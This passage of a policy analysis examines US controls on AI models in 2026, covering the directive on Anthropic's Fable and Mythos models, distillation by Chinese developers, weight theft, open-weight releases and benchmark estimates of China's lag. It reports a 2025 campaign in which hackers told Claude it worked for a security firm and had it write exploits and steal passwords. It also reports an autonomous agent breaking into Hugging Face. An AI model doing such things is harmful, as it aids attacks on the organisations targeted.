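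The partner was Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. Anthropic confirms that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, but it disputes how much this mattered. When Anthropic repeated the tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same exploit. If that is right, Chinese hackers could get from a domestic model whatever the directive withheld. But Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and the government has not published its evidence.

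Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes that kind of assessment. He also acknowledged that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, had not gone through their usual process, which is not required for an is-informed letter. Anthropic says researchers at the same centre found its safeguards extraordinarily strong, both before and after the fix. Both accounts can be true, since strong safeguards may still have a serious flaw, but neither explains why the deadline was only 90 minutes.

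The suspicion that the government was punishing Anthropic comes from an earlier dispute. In February and March, after the company resisted military uses such as mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the administration labelled it a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. In August a federal judge in California found those measures "illegal and baseless" (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's supporting record as "slim". But in September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under another law.

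Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June directive. On the other hand, officials lifted the controls within three weeks and asked OpenAI to hold back its new model the same month. Even the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank strongly critical of the administration's approach, concedes that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos.

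OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order. Sacks says Anthropic had already turned down a request, which would explain the difference. Outsiders cannot check his account while the evidence stays secret. A public rule that applied to every developer would make the charge of favouritism much easier to answer. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could define the worrying capabilities and publish a temporary control under 0Y521, a category for items it has not yet classified.

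### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

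No published rule required OpenAI to wait. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that none was needed, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler came close to agreeing when a congressman asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

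The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Adam Conner, who wrote the think tank's earlier analysis, asked in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that officials were still refusing to release details.

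There is a reasonable case for acting privately, since a public description of what worries officials about a model could help attackers, and Congress would take months to write a law for a capability that appeared in April. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. But officials can keep a particular flaw secret and still disclose which models need review and how long it takes. Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a statute with clear standards. Such a statute would also suit established developers, which can afford compliance costs more easily than smaller competitors.

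Controlling when a model is released can modestly affect the contest with China. A 30-day review equals between a seventh and a quarter of the four-to-seven-month gap that the AI Security Institute found between closed and open-weight models on cyber tasks. American utilities and banks will be safer when everyone else gets the model if they use the month to fix their software. Otherwise, American customers will have waited a month for little benefit.

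### Weights and the First Amendment

A broader licensing system would also raise a constitutional question, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to require permission before someone speaks. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government used export controls to restrict encryption software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning is harder to apply to model weights, because nobody writes them line by line and people learn almost nothing by reading them. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and modify them, and the models' output is largely language.

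Vagle proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to decide. The Supreme Court set out the classic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case: the censor must decide quickly, the courts must review the decision promptly, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a ban. The June directive included none of these protections.

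Protecting weights as speech would matter most to a developer who wants to publish them, because the developer loses control of them on release and the government can intervene only beforehand. It would matter less for Fable, because Anthropic was selling a service and did not want to publish the weights. A challenger would therefore have to rely on the speech in the model's answers, or on users' right to receive it.

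### The companies' own bans and the 2025 hacking campaign

American developers had shut out most Chinese customers long before the Commerce Department acted. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, although Microsoft said at the time that eligible Chinese customers of its Azure cloud could still use OpenAI's models from data centres outside the mainland. Anthropic and Google did not offer their models in mainland China either.

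A Chinese company could get around location blocks by signing up through a subsidiary in Singapore, so in September 2025 Anthropic changed its rules to cover ownership. It barred any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries where it does not sell, wherever that organisation operates. It argued that Chinese law could force such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use its models to help China's military or to train competing models. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. BIS adopted a similar 50 percent test for subsidiaries of Entity List companies later that month and suspended it in November, while Anthropic kept its rule in place.

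A determined intelligence service can get around such a ban. In mid-September 2025, about the time the new terms took effect, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few.

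The hackers built a system that divided each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to Claude. They told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm. Claude scanned networks, wrote exploit code, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. The hackers chose the targets and stepped in for a few decisions, such as whether to move from scanning to breaking in. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. It also found that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results.

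Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces others would need to verify its account. The company also benefits when people believe its models are powerful and its monitoring works. Even so, the episode is useful evidence about API controls, because it reflects badly on the company in one respect. People Anthropic had banned from its service had used that service to attack others.

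Because Anthropic had kept its model's weights private, it could see the requests, close the group's accounts and warn the victims. This is an example, within a company, of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own computers, no American firm would have seen the requests.

### A rule for every foreigner in a policy aimed at China

The June directive applied to everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a US permanent resident. That is more than 95 percent of the world's people, whereas China has about 17 percent of the world's population. Chinese users who followed Anthropic's terms already had no access. Those who had gained access under false names lost it only because Anthropic turned the models off for everyone.

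If the company had been able to sort users by nationality, the result might have been worse. Nationality checks would affect every user, and professional spies are the best equipped to pass them. An intelligence officer with convincing American documents could have kept an account while a British hospital lost one. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider how they would establish users' nationality. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data, presumably for this purpose.

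The directive also covered foreign researchers inside Anthropic. Rozenshtein points out that a control on access to weights could shut out some of the people needed to repair the flaw that worried the government. Over time, such a control would make it harder for American developers to hire from abroad, which would weaken the lead the controls are supposed to protect.

The best argument for worldwide scope is that companies can get around any narrower rule. A reseller in a third country can pass Chinese customers' prompts to an American model, just as a data centre in Malaysia can rent them American chips. But for chips, BIS relies on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and Anthropic applies a similar ownership test to its models. Combined with identity checks on the heaviest users and monitoring for suspicious requests, such a test would focus on Chinese organisations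 and the firms that front for them. It would still miss some, as the 2025 campaign showed, but it would not cut off a law firm's staff in Canada.

The directive put almost no pressure on Beijing. China had no lawful access to lose, and Washington asked it for nothing in return for restoring the models. The brief period when only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5 did give them a head start in defending their networks, which is the kind of direct advantage the United States seeks from its AI lead. But customers in friendly countries learned that Washington could switch off in a single evening a model they depended on, and Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers were soon calling this power a "kill switch". Customers who want protection against another shutdown can download an open-weight model, and many of the best are Chinese.

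## How capability spreads through copying and open release

A developer can keep a model private and still lose control of its capabilities. Weights are far easier to copy than chips, and a rival without the weights can still train its own model on the original's answers, a method called distillation. Chinese developers can therefore gain American capabilities by theft or distillation. They also publish strong models of their own, which anyone Washington has shut out can download.

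### What distillation copies

To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts, collects the answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. If the answers include the working, the student can also learn how to break a problem into steps or when to use a tool. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a less direct method, in which DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide. Such grades can guide reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours those that score well.

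DeepSeek showed how well distillation works in January 2025, when it trained small models on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its own R1 model. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6 percent of the problems in an American school mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it directly with reinforcement learning instead.

The student learns mainly what the prompts cover, and it does not receive the teacher's weights, training data or software. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but the models had copied ChatGPT's style better than its knowledge, and tests showed little improvement on tasks that the examples did not cover.

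The student model must also be capable already, and getting it to that point takes most of the computing. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2 percent of V3's pretraining data. Those tokens are unusually valuable, but they improve a model that already took many chips to build.

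### Why it resembles ordinary use

A prompt written for distillation may ask for a careful data analysis, as thousands of paying customers do. Anthropic says it recognises a distillation campaign when variations of one prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Spreading distillation prompts over many accounts hides the pattern. In a June letter to US lawmakers, which Lawfare describes, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which is normal for a programmer. Many such accounts belong to resellers. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation prompts with unrelated customers' requests.

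A developer can also train on an American model's answers without contacting the company, by buying other people's conversations with the model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct campaigns. Answers that users post on the web can also end up in training data without anyone planning it.

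### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all accused Chinese companies of distillation in February. OpenAI's memo to a House committee, quoted in written testimony by Yusuf Mahmood, described "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" and named DeepSeek. Anthropic's February post, its June letter and its September threat report, as summarised in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, include these figures:

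| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | reported in February | over 150,000 | – |
| Moonshot AI | reported in February | over 3.4 million | – |
| MiniMax | reported in February | over 13 million | – |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April–5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | May–July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
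| Moonshot AI | May–July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days, June–July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding their totals could count some exchanges twice. The table is weak evidence that distillation grew as fast as the numbers did, because an exchange can be anything from a one-line answer to a long programming session, and Anthropic may have become better at spotting campaigns.

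Anthropic attributed the February campaigns "with high confidence" using internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. One distillation case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) involved one of its newest products, a Fable- or Mythos-class model. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

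China's Commerce Ministry called the US government's version of these claims "groundless and legally unsound". *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper. DeepSeek said in 2025 that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though its base model had probably picked up some of their output from the web.

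Tian is right that the technique is common, and Anthropic agrees. The dispute is over permission, because American developers' terms forbid using their models to train competitors. Critics add that American companies also took a lot of material without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over its use of pirated books. That weakens their moral complaint, but it doesn't change how much Chinese developers gained.

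### How much it contributes

The boldest estimate comes from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, which published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) on 8 September. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens", and call distillation the core of Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Billions of tokens are a small supplement by volume, so the claim has to rest on the tokens' quality.

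Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, says only that distillation is "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models, as quoted in Just Security. EconoTimes notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic estimated how much distillation contributed overall.

*ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that ByteDance's founder barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. As of August, Anthropic had not accused the company of distilling its models. ByteDance still became one of China's leading developers, so distillation doesn't seem essential, but it has far more money and chips than a firm like Moonshot.

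Anthropic reasonably cautions that Chinese AI progress depends partly on distilling American models, so it shouldn't be taken as proof that chip controls have failed. It adds that distilling at scale takes advanced chips, which it sees as another reason to restrict them. But if training on copied answers lets a developer get more from each chip, a given limit on chips slows that developer less.

Anthropic said in October that new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 percent less data to harvest, though it can measure this only for campaigns it detects. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their rules on training models with their outputs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* reports that Z.AI's next model may slip from November to 2027, and that Moonshot may take 12 months or longer between major models instead of six. If these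 delays happen, it will be hard to tell how much the safeguards contributed, because the rule on rented chips took effect in the same month.

### The US government's response

On 23 April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reports that the State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that these steps would frighten Chinese labs.

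Later proposals went further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad limits on open models, according to Lawfare. Sanctions could deprive Moonshot of customers and suppliers, but they would not remove its models from computers that already have them. Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models.

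### Theft of weights and methods

A thief who takes the weights gets the whole model, including abilities that no prompt would have drawn out. The owner still has the original, so may not notice the theft. A 671-gigabyte file, the size of DeepSeek V3's weights, would take about 90 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take about six days, giving its security staff much longer to react.

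In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for weights, defined by the attacker each should stop:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable states
5. those states' highest-priority operations

RAND judged that reaching the fifth level would take years and need government help. Anthropic's 2025 security standard for its strongest models did not cover theft by state programmes that specifically targeted the company. This gap matters because American officials worry most about theft by China's intelligence services.

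Most known cases involve methods or leaks. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips and data-centre software while working with Chinese companies. In 2023 a hacker read OpenAI employees' internal discussions of their technology but did not reach the systems that held its models. The same year, someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

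No government has publicly shown that Chinese hackers stole an American frontier model's weights, but they do try to break into companies that might hold them. CrowdStrike linked Chinese groups to more than 58 percent of targeted state-sponsored attacks on technology companies, according to The Washington Times (2026). Stolen methods may be worth more over time than stolen weights, because weights become outdated within months, while a better way to train models or connect chips improves every later model.

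### What controls can reach after publication

When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can obtain them without theft. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Beijing officially encourages such releases, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks it has not decided how to balance openness against control.

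Export law mostly exempts published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. BIS could end the exemption for American developers, but Chinese developers would carry on publishing. American developers would also have to check everyone who downloads a model, which Just Security says would destroy "the core of open access".

In September 2026, Joe Khawam argued in Lawfare that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The chips needed to run a model are an obvious candidate. Moonshot's Kimi K3, published on 27 July, has 2.8 trillion weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. A small hospital could therefore download K3 but probably couldn't run it.

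64 chips are a low barrier for a Chinese company. Under the November rule, a foreign data centre can provide Chinese customers with up to 758 H200s without a licence, enough for 11 systems of that size. Many users also need far less than K3. Commey cites the AI Security Institute's estimate that one long simulated cyberattack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Chip controls can therefore limit how many people a published model serves at once and slow the training of its successor, but they will not stop a small group of hackers.

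The government could also try to stop American websites from hosting the weights or American companies from using them. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that Supreme Court rulings have left the government only "a narrow path". One obstacle is that no statute clearly gives BIS power over published weights. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear permission from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance, and in *Loper Bright* (2024) it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

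A new statute would still raise the unsettled question of whether the First Amendment protects model weights. A Chinese developer has no First Amendment rights in China, but in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail. The government's best precedent is the 2025 TikTok case, in which the Court upheld a forced sale because Congress feared a foreign adversary would collect users' data. That reasoning is harder to apply to a model running on an American company's computers, because the model need not send any data to China.

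A requirement to test models before release might fit the narrow path better than a ban. An essay in Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce risks, as other developers do. American law could impose such a requirement only on developers within its reach, and most of the strongest open models come from developers outside it.

### When withholding is worthwhile

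Withholding a model delays some people more than others. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mostly to one of its own research models. Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the attack with commercial American models, but these rejected the requests because the evidence contained real malicious code. The team completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own machines.

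Commey models when this kind of harm to defenders outweighs the delay to attackers. The analysis includes three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, which can look for a substitute; opportunistic attackers, who mostly use whatever is freely available; and defenders. A developer can keep its AI model behind an API, give chosen defenders early access before publishing it, or publish it at once, with or without safeguards.

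The main variable is λ, the yearly rate at which a sophisticated adversary finds a substitute. The average wait is 1/λ years. Theft, distillation, independent work and a foreign release each have their own rate, and the rates add up. In the simplest version, with attack and defence weighted equally, withholding beats publishing with safeguards if

*q* × ρ / (ρ + λ) > *G*

Here *q* is the capability the adversary would gain from the model, and ρ is the discount rate, which makes later years count for less. The fraction is the discounted share of the future in which withholding leaves the adversary without a substitute. *G* is the net yearly gain from publishing, excluding the effect on that adversary. It equals better defence and other benefits, minus opportunistic misuse and the harm from being unable to recall the weights.

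Commey's illustrative values include *q* = 1.10 and ρ = 0.35. If an adversary would need four years on average to find a substitute, λ is 0.25. If a Chinese developer is also likely to publish an equivalent model, with an average wait of two years, λ rises by 0.5 to 0.75. Defenders can use the Chinese model too, so an American release helps them less and *G* falls.

| | λ | Adversary's average wait | Left side | *G* | Better choice |
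|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Chinese release expected | 0.25 | 4 years | 0.64 | 0.52 | Withhold |
| Chinese release expected in two years | 0.75 | 16 months | 0.35 | 0.41 | Publish |

Commey warns against using the four-to-seven-month lag of open models on cyber tasks to estimate how long an adversary would have to wait, because a similar test score does not mean that an attacker has an adequate substitute for a particular task. Using the lag this way would favour publishing even more.

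Early access for defenders often does better than either choice. In the full version of the model, with Commey's starting values, the best policy is to give chosen defenders access for 1.72 years and then publish. If defenders take about five months on average to deploy protection and the adversary takes about 12.6 months to find a substitute, a 30-day head start gives an 18 percent chance that protection is ready in time, compared with 70 percent for a one-year head start.

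The model includes harm and benefit to society but not national advantage. An official who values the American lead for its own sake would see a further drawback to publishing the weights, since Chinese developers could build on them.

Its weakest assumption is that openness brings large everyday benefits, such as privacy, competition and local control. Commey calls the ranking of these benefits across policies the most consequential structural assumption. The starting values are 0.34 a year for safeguarded open weights and 0.08 for controlled access, and neither comes from data. Without that difference of 0.26, *G* falls to 0.26 in the first case and 0.15 in the second, and withholding is better in both.

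## Whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI

American officials restrict China's access to chips to slow its AI development, but many people doubted that this was working after Moonshot released the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot claimed that K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model (Gordon, 2026). Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) concluded that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. Most of the tests and indexes published that year put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind. Even an exact figure would not show whether the controls had worked, because nobody knows how far behind China would be if it had all the chips it wanted.

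### The missing comparison

The capability lag is the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. The effect of the controls is the difference between that lag and the one that would exist if Washington had never restricted chips:

delay caused by the controls = actual lag − lag without controls

Suppose Chinese models trail American ones by seven months. If they would have trailed by three months without the controls, the controls delayed them by four. If they would have trailed by nine, because engineers with plenty of chips would have had less reason to economise, the controls sped them up by two. The lag is only a rough upper limit on how much the controls delayed China's best models, since the delay could be longer if Chinese developers would otherwise have overtaken the Americans.

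There is almost no record of how Chinese and American chatbots compared before the controls, because BIS issued its first rule in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Economists therefore can't use the years before the policy to estimate the missing figure, a common approach in other cases.

The controls also kept changing. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. The model's success in December 2024 shows what a good team could do with chips that Washington had allowed, but it is little evidence of how the stricter limits that came later would work. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad or buy diverted ones, so the record since 2022 shows only the effect of controls that companies could get around.

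### Training, serving customers and running experiments

A chip shortage can limit the size of a developer's training runs, the number of customers it can serve and the number of ideas it can test. These effects may differ in size, and benchmarks measure only some of them.

A developer with 10,000 H100s might use 6,000 to answer customers' requests and the other 4,000 to train models. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, those 4,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out in November 2025. The 4,000 chips could do that training in about a month. They would need ten years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates Elon Musk's company xAI used to train Grok 4.

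Before a full training run, developers try out ideas on smaller models. An experiment of 10²³ operations would occupy the 4,000 chips for about 18 hours, so the developer could run roughly 500 a year if it did nothing else. A rival with 40,000 spare chips could run 5,000. A shortage of experiments is hard to see in any one model, because its effect is that some discoveries are made a year later or not at all.

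Each new customer takes chips away from research. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that OpenAI put a large part of its computing power into next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers. Moonshot's price increase is weaker evidence of the same pressure. It charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, compared with $4 for its predecessor K2.6, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models. But K3 is also larger and better, so Moonshot might have raised the price even with plenty of chips.

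A benchmark tests one copy of a model at a time. Controls could therefore stop a Chinese company from serving hundreds of millions of users without lowering its models' scores.

### The compute gap

Estimates of the difference in computing power vary widely, mainly because they measure different things. In 2025 researchers working with Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the AI supercomputers they could identify and China had 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. Their data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. The production estimates Feith cited for 2026 imply a ratio between 43 to one and 111 to one, but they compare American output with Huawei's alone and leave out the chips China imports, rents or smuggles.

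Spending gives another rough comparison. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). Alibaba's plan comes to about $18 billion a year, a ninth of the American companies' average.

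The difference is also large for single models. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 on its capabilities index, on which higher is better:

| Model | Country | Released | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 146.9 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
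| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 143.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.1 |

Grok 4 was trained with about 120 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, came out four months earlier and scored less than one point higher. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for the first three models "speculative", and xAI may have used its chips unusually inefficiently. Still, GPT-5 was trained with about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored only four points higher.

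Fast growth helps explain how such a large gap in compute can go with a short lag. A developer's effective compute is the number of operations it uses multiplied by how efficiently it uses them. If, for illustration, every developer's effective compute grows tenfold a year, one with half the leader's effective compute is only 3.6 months behind, and one with a tenth is a year behind. But if chip limits slow the follower's growth, the lag gets longer every month, which is why supporters of controls expect the main effect to come later.

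### From index points to months

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. As Epoch AI explains, it gives more weight to harder tests and needs at least four results for each model. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of *G* points corresponds to a lag of about

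12 × *G* / 14 months

K3 scored 157.3, the highest of any Chinese model in the September data. Epoch AI's trend line for the best models was at 163.4 on the day K3 came out, which implies a lag of 5.2 months. Measured against Fable 5, the actual leader at 162.5, the lag is 4.4 months. It is also 4.4 months when counted from March, when GPT-5.4 Pro became the first American model to beat K3's score. The 90 percent interval for K3's score allows a lag of three to seven months behind the trend line.

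The same calculation for earlier models, each the best Chinese scorer when it came out, gives:

| Model | Released | Score | Trend line that day | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 149.6 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 153.6 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 160.0 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
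| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 161.1 | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 163.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 |

Chinese models' lag behind US models grew for five quarters after R1, then shrank over the next three months. The growth may suggest that the controls work, since Chinese developers were running out of chips bought under looser rules, while the later drop may suggest that they fail. Neither is strong evidence, because one good model can change the lag by two months.

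Other methods give different estimates. In a published comparison of the two countries, based on scores from December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. For the first months of 2026, it reported that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, were four months and 8 points behind closed ones. By the formula above, 8 points corresponds to a lag of nearly seven months.

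American models have also improved since September. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, well above the earlier trend. K3 is 16.7 points lower, or 14 months behind by the formula, but an American model had first passed K3's score only eight months before. When the leading models improve faster, the gap in points grows faster than the gap in time. Both figures are also based on K3 as China's best model, though Chinese developers had had nearly four months to improve on it.

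### What government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, runs Chinese models on its own servers. To score models, it assumes that the chance of a model solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and it estimates both from the full set of results. It gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

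CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested two months. The difference came largely from the choice of tests:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 96% | 90% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 78% | 44% |
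| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 71% | about 32% |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro did nearly as well on the well-known mathematics and science tests, but much worse on two tests whose questions developers could not easily have trained on. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it did not pick those two for their results. CAISI's evaluation and Epoch AI's index both place V4 Pro close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier.

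In June Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and said its programming ability fell between that of two recent Claude models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it similar to the six-month-old GPT-5.2 in overall ability and to the four-month-old Opus 4.6 in hacking. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8.

The public government results for K3 cover only hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested K3 on The Last Ones, a small simulated network that Claude Mythos Preview first completed in April. K3 completed it three months after Mythos, but only once in ten attempts, while the best publicly released American models had managed six or seven. In 41 tests of writing exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the strongest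 models did so in about 20. The testers call these results preliminary, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability depends on that one benchmark.

CAISI is part of the same department as BIS, and its parent agency, NIST, describes it as central to advancing American leadership in AI. Both agencies would welcome a finding that China lags. Outsiders can't rerun CAISI's private tests, but its overall figures closely match Epoch AI's index, so a serious bias in them is unlikely.

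### Why the measured lag may be wrong

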